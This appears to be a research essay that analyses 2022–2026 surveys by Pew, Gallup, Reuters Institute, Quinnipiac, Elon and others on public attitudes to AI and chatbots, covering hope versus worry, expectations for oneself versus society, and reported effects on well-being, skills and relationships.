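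One draft question asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Participants gave it more thought than the other general questions about AI, but many would not choose. One in India described herself as "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called the 15th employee of his company, but he was also uneasy about job losses in his country and afraid that AI might eventually kill people. Even an answer split equally between hope and worry would have left out most of what he felt.

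Other participants wanted to know whose future the question was about. One in the UK was not very worried personally but worried about jobs, especially for people at the start of their careers. Another, in India, thought that AI could ruin lives now but might improve. A single answer to the draft question would have combined feelings about different people and different times.

Gallup replaced the draft with separate yes-or-no questions about whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on. People can report mixed feelings this way, but not the proportions. The Indian participant would probably give the same answers as someone who was 30% hopeful and 70% worried. The new questions also don't distinguish between worry for oneself and worry for others. A longer questionnaire could ask about each feeling, then which is strongest, and then on whose behalf the person feels it.

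The interviews show that some people with carefully considered opinions can't accurately answer a question that makes them choose between hope and worry. With about a dozen participants per country, they can't show what proportion of the public would reject that choice. Lau and Nugroho also found that many people who had heard of AI but never used it could give reasons for their views, and one explained that the tools improve with more training data. This is reassuring for surveys of the general public, because about half the US public doesn't use chatbots. But Gallup will keep checking how well non-users understand the questions before it draws firm conclusions.

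### Whether "AI" means chatbots

Gallup began each interview by asking what AI meant to the participant. People mostly talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans said "ChatGPT" even when they had other AI tools in mind. If everyone thought like this, surveys about AI would in effect measure opinions of chatbots.

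Pew's open question suggests a looser connection. The 29% who thought of chatbots first were by far the largest group but still a minority. Another 6% named generative AI or large language models and 7% named images and videos, which brings the total for programs that generate text or pictures to 42%. Search engines came first for 3%. A negative opinion instead of a technology came from 4%, while 16% gave answers outside Pew's categories and 8% did not answer. Fewer than one person in 200 mentioned driverless cars, or AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

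The Gallup and Pew results aren't directly comparable, because Gallup's participants had a whole conversation in which to mention chatbots, while Pew's respondents typed a few words. Pew's question also captures only the first association. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT on hearing "AI" may think of weapons or unemployment when then asked about society in 20 years.

Some pollsters tell people what they mean by AI. Quinnipiac's interviewers describe it as technology that lets computers do tasks that humans typically do, such as creating text and images and making decisions. The same questionnaire also asks about military targeting and data centres. Gallup tried a similarly abstract definition and found that it confused people. Its final definition mentions writing text, creating images, audio and video, and answering questions, and it names tools familiar in each country. Researchers should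 therefore learn more about public views of chatbots from Gallup's World Poll than from most surveys of "AI".

Even within one poll, opinions about AI depend on its use. Quinnipiac's net score was −2 for AI in health care, −21 for day-to-day life and −37 for education. No single figure for "AI" could represent all three, and chatbots would not necessarily score the same as the average.

Questions that do name chatbots get much more favorable answers. When Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users about the effects of using one, 61% said it helps their productivity and 9% said it hurts. The figures were 58% and 10% for how informed they are, and 43% and 22% for their creativity. The net scores are +52, +48 and +21, compared with −24 for the effect of AI on society. But the chatbot questions went only to users and were about their own lives at present, so the gap doesn't show that Americans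 like chatbots and dislike AI.

A clean test would ask half of a sample about "AI" and the other half about "chatbots" in otherwise identical words. This would be easy to arrange, since Pew already splits its sample in half to ask about different chatbot brands. Until then, surveys about AI are a reasonable guide to hopes and fears about chatbots when the question names something chatbots do, such as answering questions or keeping people company. They are a poor guide to how favourably people regard chatbots overall, because someone can object to AI or fear it on other grounds and still expect only good from a chatbot. For example, about two thirds of Americans opposed the construction of new data centres in the autumn of 2026, according to Political Wire. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might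 threaten human survival.

### Changes from 2022 to autumn 2026

Pew, Bentley-Gallup and Ipsos have each repeated a general question about AI for several years. The table gives the negative answer first and the positive answer second. The Pew and Bentley-Gallup figures are for the US, and the Ipsos figures are international averages.

| Year | Pew: more concerned / more excited | Bentley-Gallup: more harm / more good | Ipsos: nervous / excited |
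|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% / 15% | – | 39% / – |
| 2023 | 52% / 10% | 40% / 10% | 52% / 54% |
| 2024 | 51% / 11% | 31% / 13% | 50% / 53% |
| 2025 | 50% / 10% | 31% / 12% | 53% / 52% |
| 2026 | 52% / 9% | 39% / 9% | 50% / 51% |

The biggest change came early. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose 14 points, and Ipsos's average for nervousness rose 13 points between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Ipsos attributes the jump to the arrival of ChatGPT. This is plausible, since two pollsters asking different questions recorded nearly the same rise just after its launch. But some of the rise may reflect a change in what people meant by AI. In early 2022 few people would have thought of a chatbot that writes essays, so later respondents may have answered the same question about a different technology.

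Pew also changed its wording once. Its first survey, in November 2021, described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked about the increased use of those programs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) measures the rise in concern from that survey, when it was 37%. Measuring from December 2022 is safer because the wording has stayed the same since then, and the rise is almost the same size. Concern among all adults has hardly changed since August 2023, though it has kept rising among those under 30.

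Bentley-Gallup's results have been much less steady. The share seeing more harm than good was 40% in 2023, according to Tech.co's *Survey*. It fell to 31% in 2024 and was still 31% in Bentley University and Gallup's *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey 2025 Report* (2025), then rose to 39% in 2026. The net score was −30 in 2023, −18 in 2024, −19 in 2025 and −30 again in 2026. With samples of more than 3,000 people, swings of that size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

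The surveys may disagree partly because Bentley-Gallup asks about the harm AI does, while Pew asks how people feel about its increasing use. After the first year of ChatGPT, people may have decided that AI was doing less damage than they had feared but remained uneasy about where it was heading. This is only a guess, though it would fit both series. Pew's question also can't detect growing alarm among people who already say they are more concerned than excited, because it offers no stronger answer.

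Quinnipiac's polls support Bentley-Gallup's account of the latest year. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. So at least some of the increase in pessimism probably came from people who had been undecided rather than optimistic.

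Attitudes have changed less outside the US, and small movements in Ipsos's averages mean little because the set of countries surveyed keeps changing. In 2025 Ipsos reported slightly more nervousness than excitement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which reproduces the Ipsos data with China included, reports slightly more excitement (53%) than nervousness (52%). In its summary of the 2026 results, Ipsos says attitudes haven't shifted much since 2023, although its headline described a deepening divide between wonder and worry.

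Stanford HAI reports that the share of people who agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024 and 59% in 2025. Nervousness about AI also rose between 2024 and 2025. A question that made people choose between hope and fear might have shown no change.

American polls from the autumn of 2026 show a similar mixture, with more fear than hope. The main finding of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a September poll with The Economist, is that hopes remain high while worry grows. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that majorities saw risks in AI and that fewer people saw benefits.

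## Expecting more good for oneself than for society

In surveys, Americans are gloomier about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. The self-society gap is the net score for oneself minus the net score for society. A positive gap means that people expect things to turn out better for themselves than for society, but not necessarily well, since scores of −10 for oneself and −30 for society also give a gap of 20 points. The expectations in this section are about AI or generative AI (programs that produce text, images or sound, including chatbots), while the figures on use are mostly about chatbots.

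### Two questions to the same Americans

The best measure comes from Pew's February 2026 survey, in which Gottfried and colleagues asked respondents what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years and on them personally.

| Expected impact of AI | On them personally | On society |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 23% | 16% |
| Equally positive and negative | 27% | 31% |
| Negative | 31% | 40% |
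| Not sure | 19% | 13% |
| Net score | −8 | −24 |

The gap between the two scores is 16 points, far too large to be sampling error. Both scores are negative, so Americans were pessimistic about what AI would do to them, though less than about what it would do to society. Fewer than one in four expected AI to be good for them. Nine of the 16 points come from fewer people expecting harm to themselves than to society, and the other seven from more people expecting good.

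As few as 13% of the respondents could have produced the whole gap, because the other 87% could have given the same answer to both questions (16% positive, 27% equal, 31% negative and 13% not sure). Expecting good for oneself but harm for society is a minority view among Americans. At most 23% can hold it, because only 23% expected mainly good for themselves, and the true figure may be much lower.

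Comparing what people expect from AI for themselves and for society requires asking both questions in the same survey. In Quinnipiac's March poll, AI scored −21 for people's day-to-day lives, and in the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post it scored −15 for society. These polls differ in wording, date and sample, so the gap between the scores is not reliable evidence that Americans are gloomier about themselves than about society.

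### The gap in other countries

For its *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford, asked a similar pair of questions in six countries. The questions were whether generative AI would make "your life" better or worse, and whether it would make society better or worse. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each country in June and July 2025. The table shows the percentages who answered "better" and "worse", with the net scores and gaps calculated from them.

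| Country | Own life: better / worse | Society: better / worse | Net scores: self / society | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 24 / 30 | 20 / 49 | −6 / −29 | 23 |
| US | 33 / 25 | 30 / 42 | +8 / −12 | 20 |
| France | 24 / 25 | 20 / 41 | −1 / −21 | 20 |
| Argentina | 49 / 11 | 46 / 25 | +38 / +21 | 17 |
| Denmark | 31 / 17 | 36 / 25 | +14 / +11 | 3 |
| Japan | 37 / 10 | 42 / 13 | +27 / +29 | −2 |
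| Average | 33 / 19 | 32 / 33 | +14 / −1 | 15 |

The gap recurs in four of the six countries. In Denmark and Japan it is too small to distinguish from zero, since the institute treats differences of two points or less in a single percentage as meaningless, and each gap combines four percentages. The gap can be large even where people are hopeful about society, as in Argentina, where they were a good deal more hopeful about themselves.

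On average, nearly the same share of people expected generative AI to improve their own lives (33%) as expected it to improve society (32%), and in Denmark and Japan more people expected society to improve than expected their own lives to. The answers differed more on harm. In all six countries, fewer people expected their own lives to get worse than expected society to get worse, and more people answered "neither better nor worse" about their own lives (39% against 27% on average). Much of the gap between personal and social expectations therefore comes from people who think that society will suffer while their own lives stay much the same.

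Pew did not offer an answer option for people who expected no change. They probably chose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", which may be why more people were unsure about the effect on themselves than on society.

Americans' score for themselves was positive in the Reuters Institute's survey (+8) and negative in Pew's (−8). Pew asked about AI in general, set a horizon of 20 years and drew a probability sample, whereas the Reuters Institute's survey filled quotas from YouGov's online panel. Pew also did its fieldwork more than half a year later. Any of these differences could have lowered Pew's score. The gap between the scores for oneself and for society was similar in both surveys (20 points in the Reuters Institute's and 16 in Pew's), so it seems to be a more reliable finding than either survey's score for oneself.

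### Optimism about oneself

The classic demonstration of unrealistic optimism is the psychologist Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980). Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events, such as owning a home or getting divorced, compared with their classmates'. On average, the students rated their chances as higher than their classmates' for the good events and lower for the bad ones. Any one student could have been right, but the students as a group can't have had better prospects than their own average.

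This explanation of the self-society gap requires assuming that people underrate their own risks compared with other people's, and that they answer questions about society by thinking of what will happen to other people. The second assumption is weaker. A woman may expect chatbots to fill public debate with falsehoods without believing that her neighbours will fare worse than she will. Her answers would add to the gap even though she hasn't underrated her own risks, so a gap alone doesn't prove bias.

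Unrealistic optimism should make people expect more good for themselves than for society, as well as less harm. Pew's figures fit that reasonably well, but the Reuters Institute's don't, because almost the whole gap there is in expected harm.

The lack of a gap in Japan is probably consistent with this explanation, because in 1995 the psychologists Steven Heine and Darrin Lehman found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese students than among Canadian ones. It is harder to explain why Denmark has almost no gap.

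### The belief that technology affects other people more

In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), the sociologist W. Phillips Davison proposed a different bias, in which people exposed to a persuasive message in the mass media expect it to influence others more than themselves. A voter may dismiss a campaign advertisement as crude and still worry about its effect on others.

This can explain attitudes to AI only if people think of a chatbot as something that influences its users' minds, as an advertisement does. That is reasonable for some fears, such as manipulation or a decline in people's thinking, but it makes little sense for unemployment, because a translator whose clients switch to a chatbot loses income however strong-minded she is.

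Unrealistic optimism leads people to expect more good and less harm for themselves than for others. The third-person effect, in which people believe they are harder to influence than others, should instead lead them to expect both less good and less harm for themselves, and to say more often that nothing will change. Reuters Institute figures for Denmark and Japan show this second pattern. In Japan, fewer people expected improvement in their own lives than in society, fewer expected their own lives to get worse than expected society to, and 45% expected no change in their own lives, compared with 38% for society.

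However, the same pattern also has a simpler explanation. In mid-2025 only 34% of people in the six countries used a generative AI system in a typical week. Someone who doesn't use one may reasonably expect little change in her own life but expect society to change because many other people do, without exaggerating her own resistance to its effects. To find evidence of a third-person effect, researchers would have to compare people who use chatbots equally often and ask them specifically about effects on the mind.

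### Knowing one's own life and reading about everyone else's

People know their own lives at first hand and know society largely through the media. In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler and the political scientist Fay Lomax Cook described the impersonal impact hypothesis, which holds that media reports change people's view of how serious a risk is for society more than their view of their own risk. If the news about AI were worse than most people's own experience of it, people would therefore expect more good from it for themselves than for society.

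People's experience with chatbots seems to be mild so far. Most chatbot users told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and few reported any damage. The effects on how they feel are smaller. Only 8% of all US adults said that using chatbots helps their happiness and 5% that it hurts, while 36% said that it does neither. The rest don't use them. Users with this sort of experience have little reason to expect disaster in their own lives, but they have probably read about mass layoffs and fake videos.

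The Reuters Institute's researchers think that news coverage and popular culture partly shape people's expectations, and that both are more favourable to AI in science than to AI in politics. Their results by sector fit this. They asked whether the use of generative AI by various organisations and professions would improve people's own dealings with them. The net score was +26 for search engine companies, +22 for scientists and +18 for healthcare professionals, but −6 for the national government and −13 for politicians and political parties. These figures suggest that people think of different things when asked about "my life" and about "society". A respondent who thinks of searching the web and seeing her doctor when asked about her life, but of politicians when asked about society, will answer the two questions differently even if she has no bias about herself.

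If news coverage drives people's answers about society, those answers should change when the coverage does, while answers about their own lives stay fairly steady. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Americans who expected generative AI to make society better fell by six points, and the share who expected it to make society worse rose by seven, taking the net score from about +1 to −12. The Reuters Institute reports no comparable change in what Americans expected for themselves. This fits the news explanation, but one change in one country is weak evidence, and people may have become more pessimistic about society because of what they saw around them.

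Even if this explanation is right, people may still be wrong about themselves or right about society. Someone who has used ChatGPT for ten months can't tell from that experience how it will affect their career over 20 years. The news may exaggerate, but it can also report harms that readers haven't yet experienced.

### Private gains and shared costs

All three of these explanations allow the gap to be a mistake, or at least a result of patchy information, but it could also be accurate. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herdsmen who share a pasture. Each herdsman keeps the whole profit from any animal he adds, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everybody. He therefore gains by adding an animal but ends up worse off when all the herdsmen do the same.

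The same can happen with chatbots. In a hypothetical group of ten people, each gains 3 units from using a chatbot, perhaps in time saved. Each person's use also costs every member of the group 0.5 units, including the user. The cost might come from online discussions that nobody trusts any more, because so many of the contributions are machine-written. The results for each person are:

| Situation | Gain | Cost | Result |
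|---|---|---|---|
| She uses a chatbot and nobody else does | 3 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | +2.5 |
| All ten use one | 3 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | −2 |
| The other nine use one and she doesn't | 0 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Nobody uses one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All ten would be better off if nobody used a chatbot than if everyone did. But whatever the others do, each person is better off by 2.5 units if she uses one (+2.5 rather than 0 if nobody else does, −2 rather than −4.5 if everyone else does). A person will therefore truthfully report a gain if she considers only her own use, and a loss if she considers everyone's.

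Writing a story invites the narrower view. Kieslich and colleagues asked for characters "with particular motivations and goals", and the natural story has one character who wants something and a chatbot that helps or hinders her. The other nine people and their chatbots stay out of sight, along with 4.5 of the 5 units of cost. (Not always, since some characters lose their jobs because an employer uses a chatbot.)

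Pew asked about the impact of AI on the respondent, which includes whatever other people, companies and governments do with it over 20 years. A respondent who took the wording literally would count all 5 units. This may partly explain why slightly more of the stories contain benefits than harms to individuals, while Pew's score for oneself is negative. The participants in the two studies also differed in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

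Shared costs explain the gap within Pew's survey much less well. In the example everybody ends at −2, so ten people who understood the situation would all answer "negative" for both themselves and society. Both net scores would be −100, leaving no gap. A gap appears only if some respondents consider just their own use when answering the personal question. If three of the ten did that and answered "positive", the net score for oneself would rise to −40 while the score for society stayed at −100.

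Accurate answers can produce a gap if losses fall unevenly. Suppose that each of the ten again gains 3 units and there are no shared losses, but one of them loses her job because of chatbots, a loss of 40 units. The group loses 10 units overall. Nine people say that chatbots are good for them and one says the opposite, which gives a net score of +80 for oneself. All ten say that the group is worse off, which gives −100. The gap of 180 points arises without any bias, because a net score is based on how many people gain or lose, not on how much.

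The ten may not know in advance which of them will lose her job. Each then has a nine in ten chance of gaining 3 units and a one in ten chance of losing 37, so the average result is a loss of 1. If asked what they expect, many would probably describe the most likely outcome, a small gain. That answer is hard to call irrational, but it leaves out the possible loss of 37 units, which matters most.

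The UK participant in Gallup's test interviews who worried mainly for people starting their careers seems to have reasoned this way. An established professional might well be right about that, but people starting their careers show the gap too. Among Americans under 30, the share expecting harm was 11 points lower for themselves than for society, compared with 9 points among older adults. Young people can't all be right that the losses will fall on someone else, unless few people lose out.

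Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people three questions: how their own use of chatbots will affect them, how everybody's use will affect them, and how everybody's use will affect most other people. If people see a shared harm, their answers should be worse for the second question than for the first. If they are unrealistically optimistic about themselves, their answers should be worse for the third than for the second. The existing surveys ask about "society" instead of other people, and don't separate a person's own use from everyone else's.

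The present evidence doesn't single out one cause. Many people expect no change in their own lives, which counts against unrealistic optimism as the main explanation. A mixture of causes seems most likely: many people who hardly use AI expect little effect on themselves, and people think of different things when they hear "my life" and "society". Some also have good reason to expect that other people will bear most of the losses.

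### Using what one expects to do harm

Kieslich and colleagues contrast hopeful stories about individuals with gloomy ones about society. They argue from this contrast that individuals will want to use chatbots despite the social damage they foresee, which leaves open who will invest in preventing that damage. The argument assumes that people expect to benefit from their own use and won't give up this benefit for other people's sake.

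The worked example shows how selfish they would have to be. A person who uses a chatbot gains 2.5 units and makes the other nine lose a total of 4.5. She would stop if she gave their losses a little more than half the weight of her own. In a large society the temptation to continue is stronger. The total loss from one person's use may be the same, but it is spread over millions of people, none of whom would notice if she stopped.

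Use has grown alongside pessimism. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 51% of people in the six countries now use a conversational AI system every week, up from 34% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. In the US, weekly use rose from 31% to 36% between 2024 and 2025, while expectations for society fell sharply, and has since reached 49%.

The same pattern appears in comparisons between countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup calls this pattern among wealthy countries the "Paradox of the Worried West". But *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found more optimism than concern across all 37 countries in Gallup's survey.

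Some Americans use chatbots and also consider AI bad for society, so the national totals don't simply combine happy users with worried non-users. In October 57% of adults called AI bad for society. Pew found in February that 49% of adults used chatbots. Even if that share had not grown by October, the two figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% of adults must belong to both groups. With Rainie and Anderson's higher figure for use (65%), the minimum is 22%. The true overlap is probably larger than either minimum, because it is unlikely that nearly every critic is a non-user.

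So some people use AI even though they think it is harming society, but it is less clear that they want to. Surveys also count contact with AI that people did not choose. In the nine countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), Simon reports that 57% of people had seen or engaged with AI-written answers in search results within a week. Search engines show these answers whether or not users ask for them. At work, somebody else may decide whether people use AI. Pew found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work, a figure that includes both enthusiasts and people whose managers expect it of them.

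Competition can push people into using a chatbot even when no one orders them to. If one job applicant uses a chatbot to polish her letter, she stands out. Once all the applicants do, none stands out, but anyone who stops will look worse than the rest. In the worked example, the gain of 3 units would disappear when everybody uses a chatbot, leaving each person at −5. Every applicant would keep using it, even though they might all wish it didn't exist. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found something similar for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). Many of the college students in their experiments valued their own TikTok or Instagram accounts but would have preferred a world without the platform.

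People may also keep using chatbots out of habit. Someone who began asking a chatbot for recipes two years ago may have continued without ever deciding that the benefit outweighed any harm it might do.

People's reasons for using AI suggest that many do benefit from it. Simon reports that 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason, and 56% chose the ability to interact in ordinary language. Only 21% said that AI gives them more reliable information than other sources. These are fairly modest private benefits, of the kind the shared-cost example assumes. But pressure may also play a part, since an employee with too much to do will also say that she values a quick answer.

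There is also little evidence about people who avoid chatbots for other people's sake. Gottfried and colleagues gave non-users five possible reasons for not using them, which were lack of interest, privacy, inaccuracy, not knowing how, and fear of what others would think, but not harm to society. Lack of interest was the most common major reason (60%), and about seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year. Some non-users may be giving up a personal benefit because of what they expect chatbots to do to everyone else, but Pew's figures can't show how many.

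Whether people want chatbots or merely use them matters to anyone setting rules. People who use chatbots because they gain from them would lose something under a limit, and may resist it even while agreeing that society needs it. Many of those who use them mainly because everybody else does might welcome a limit that applied to everyone.

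## Well-being: support, skills and human contact

People's views of how chatbots affect well-being depend on which aspect they are asked about. Most chatbot users say chatbots make them neither happier nor unhappier. Many say they now think and write better, and about half have had a chatbot's help with a medical condition. Yet most Americans expect AI to weaken the bonds between people, and most are not confident that others will keep thinking for themselves. These fears of isolation and lost skills also recur in the stories that Kieslich and colleagues collected, but few users say that chatbots have isolated them or dulled their thinking.

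In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 2,605 chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt various aspects of their lives. In May, Rainie and Anderson surveyed 1,505 US adults about AI's future effect on people, and asked the 1,163 language-model users among them how AI had affected them so far. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports what 5,023 adults expected in June 2025 from the growing use of AI. The table compares users' experience with the public's expectations. Its figures for relationships and creativity come from Gottfried and Kennedy, and the others from Rainie and Anderson.

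| | Users on themselves so far: better / worse | Adults on people in future: hopeful / fearful |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 13% / 15% | 5% / 50% |
| Creativity | 43% / 22% | 16% / 53% |
| Critical thinking | 42% / 8% | 15% / 55% |
| Motivation | 52% / 5% | 15% / 46% |

The two columns describe different people and times, so they don't contradict each other. For critical thinking and motivation, "fearful" means only that people are not confident others will keep these qualities, which is weaker than expecting them to decline. Still, relationships are the only item on which users don't report a net gain for themselves.

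### Mood and mental health

Among chatbot users, 16% told Pew that chatbots help their happiness, 9% said chatbots hurt it, and 74% said neither. Few reported strong effects (4% "helps a lot", 3% "hurts a lot"). Many may have answered "neither" because they use chatbots for practical tasks such as editing emails. Only 20% of users ever turn to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 8% for companionship.

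Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) is about people who do take personal matters to AI. YouGov surveyed 1,000 of them for Elon University in May 2026. Elon calls them "AI companion users", a very broad label that covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The most common purpose was entertainment (66%), while fewer people discussed their feelings (32%) or wanted company when lonely (20%). Most used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT (83%), while 8% had used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters.

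After talking to AI, 77% of these people often or sometimes feel better, and 16% often or sometimes feel worse. Half find AI very or moderately helpful for talking about their mental health. These results are compatible with Pew's, partly because Elon surveyed people with more personal uses. The 77% also includes people who only sometimes feel better, and even someone who feels better after every conversation may be no happier at the end of the year.

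In many of the written answers, respondents said they like being able to talk to a chatbot without being judged. One praised AI as "endlessly patient and always polite". Another hides their depression from friends and family so as not to worry them, and tells the chatbot about it instead. A third uses AI to voice suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". People may confide in a chatbot because no one will act on what they say, but someone in danger may need another person to step in.

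These users were much gloomier about the future. 47% thought that chatbots and other AI tools would definitely or probably make mental health problems more common, and only 20% thought this unlikely (Rainie and Husser, 2026, tables for *The Rise of AI Companions*). In Elon's July 2025 poll, the general public had already expected AI to do more harm than good to all 12 human capacities listed, including mental well-being (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Public fears about the impact of AI systems*).

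46% of US adults told Kennedy and colleagues that AI should play at least a small part in supporting people's mental health, while 73% said it should play no part in advising people about their faith in God. Someone may well accept a chatbot as an addition to a therapist and still dread a society where many people have only the chatbot.

### Advice about physical health

Health advice is one of the more common uses of chatbots. In Pew's survey, 42% of users said they have asked a chatbot for medical advice, and 40% for diet and fitness information. Rainie and Anderson found that language models had played a role in managing a medical condition for 49% of users.

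Among companion users in Elon's survey, 61% find AI very or moderately helpful for talking about their health problems, but only 38% say the same about romantic or sexual problems. One likely reason is that people can check a good deal of medical information, for example by asking a pharmacist whether two drugs are safe together, but have no similar way to check advice on whether to leave a husband. Two thirds of the users in Rainie and Anderson's survey said they check AI's accuracy against other kinds of sources.

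However, "helpful" is the user's own judgment, and someone who follows bad advice but recovers anyway may be just as satisfied. Non-users are warier, and 45% of them told Pew that distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason for not using them. The figures on use and satisfaction don't show whether people expect health advice from chatbots to make them healthier.

### Skills and thinking

Users most often report gains in learning and writing. 52% told Rainie and Anderson that their motivation to learn new skills had improved, 49% that their written communication had improved, and 39% that their decision-making had. For both writing and decision-making, 6% reported a decline. Social skills came last, with 18% reporting improvement and 9% reporting decline.

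Alongside these gains, the same users reported misgivings about how they used language models. About half (51%) felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, and 39% felt at times that they were cheating. In answer to a separate question, 39% said they were growing too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Only 8% said their critical thinking had got worse, so at least 31% felt they were growing too dependent without reporting a decline.

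These answers make sense if people judge a skill by what they produce with the chatbot's help. A clerk who has a chatbot draft her letters may truthfully say that her written communication has improved, because her letters are better. She won't find out whether she can still write a good one alone until the chatbot is unavailable. Her dependence is easier to notice because she uses the chatbot every day, while a skill fades gradually.

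Question wording probably matters too. In both surveys, nearly the same share of users credited chatbots with making them more creative (43% for Pew and 45% for Rainie and Anderson). But 22% told Pew that chatbots hurt their creativity, while only 8% told Rainie and Anderson that theirs had worsened. Most of the 22% chose "hurts a little", which may be easier to admit than having become less creative.

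People expect AI to harm others' creative thinking more than their decision-making or problem-solving. Kennedy and colleagues found that 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. For making difficult decisions, 40% expected people to get worse and 19% better, and for solving problems the figures were 38% and 29%. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports the same pattern from a later survey. This may be because people still count a problem as solved if AI helped, but don't see an idea that came from AI as really their own.

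*Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* (Selim, Basu and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews of 42 to 75 minutes with 23 postgraduates who used ChatGPT, covering what they did with it and how it made them feel. Some felt more effective. One said that it "makes me feel I am more capable", and another felt like an accomplished poet after asking it for a poem. But 15 had noticed a decline in their essay writing, 13 in their ability to search for information, and five in programming and analysis.

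One student described first using ChatGPT for a single homework question, then getting used to it, and finally being unable to review the literature alone. Another knew the habit was a problem but gave in every time. A third no longer saw the point of resisting, asking "why bother learning these things if ChatGPT already is better than me".

The study's totals are less reliable than its quotations. Selim and colleagues count 12 students under "deskilling", though 15 had noticed their essay writing get worse. For every theme, the total equals the number of students quoted, so they may have counted only those students and not everyone who shared the view. The quotations show a good deal of ambivalence, since all 19 students quoted on the benefits are also quoted on at least one of the harms.

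These students sound far more worried about their own abilities than the users in national surveys do. Long interviews give people time to think of drawbacks, but students are also unusual in that their essays are set as practice. An office worker who leaves a report to a chatbot saves time, but a student who leaves an essay to one misses that practice.

### Purpose

For some of the students, worry about skills turned into despair about the future. Selim and colleagues count 11 of the 23 as despairing or pessimistic. "If AI can do everything much, much better than what should I do?" asked one. Another wondered why anyone should cram medical books when ChatGPT already has the information in them. These students had expected to matter because of what they could do, and much of their pessimism came from watching a program do it faster rather than from worry about pay or employment.

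American adults in general also lean towards pessimism about purpose. When Rainie and Anderson made them choose between two statements, 64% chose the one saying that AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks, and 36% chose the one saying that AI will let us find greater purpose by freeing people from most routine tasks. Respondents had to pick one, though, and both statements assume that AI will take over a great many tasks. On the survey's question about motivation and purpose, which allowed more answers, pessimists still outnumbered optimists by three to one but were not a majority.

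Some users also support the hopeful statement, such as the Claude users who told Anthropic that they wanted more time for their families or for reading. Believing that AI is smarter than they are doesn't usually lead people to despair. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 56% of users thought that AI models were smarter than they were, but only 7% said that thinking about AI always or very often made them feel obsolete, and 5% said it made them feel useless that often.

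### Why people report little effect on relationships but expect a large one

In Pew's survey, 72% of chatbot users saw no effect on their relationships with other people. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026) gives a similar result from a poll of 504 adults. Among those who had talked to a chatbot, about 64% had noticed no change in their sense of connection, 22% felt less connected and 14% felt more connected.

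Expectations about people in general are much more pessimistic. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 69% expected AI to weaken human bonds, and nearly half of those expected it to weaken them a lot. Kennedy and colleagues let people answer "neither" or "not sure", and half still expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. People also raised this fear without being asked about it. When Kennedy and colleagues asked those who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections.

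Chatbot users also fear the technology's effect on society, so personal experience evidently doesn't dispel the fear. Among Elon's companion users, only 7% said that AI at times makes them feel lonely, and 6% that it at times discourages them from talking to other people. Yet 57% expected chatbots and other AI tools to increase isolation and loneliness in society, and just 13% thought this unlikely. According to Rainie and Husser, the heaviest users were no more hopeful than the rest.

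This is partly because people think others are more at risk than they are, as they do about AI's effects generally. Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2025) quotes a 27-year-old daily AI user who told interviewers that "people are social by nature and we need other people", and who thought that relying on AI for connection could make it harder to deal with human beings. A person with plenty of friends can believe this and still feel safe herself.

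Chatbot use can also affect the other person in a relationship. Suppose a man used to ring his sister for advice about his children and now asks ChatGPT. He may tell Pew that chatbots have made no difference, since the two of them get on as well as ever. His sister has lost a weekly phone call, but she can't report that to Pew, which asks people only about the effects of their own chatbot use. A question about human bonds in general covers her loss as well.

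The man himself may not notice the change, because nobody counts the conversations they would otherwise have had. It may also be too early for much to have changed, since only 17% of Elon's companion users had been talking to AI for three years or more, and friendships can take longer than that to fade.

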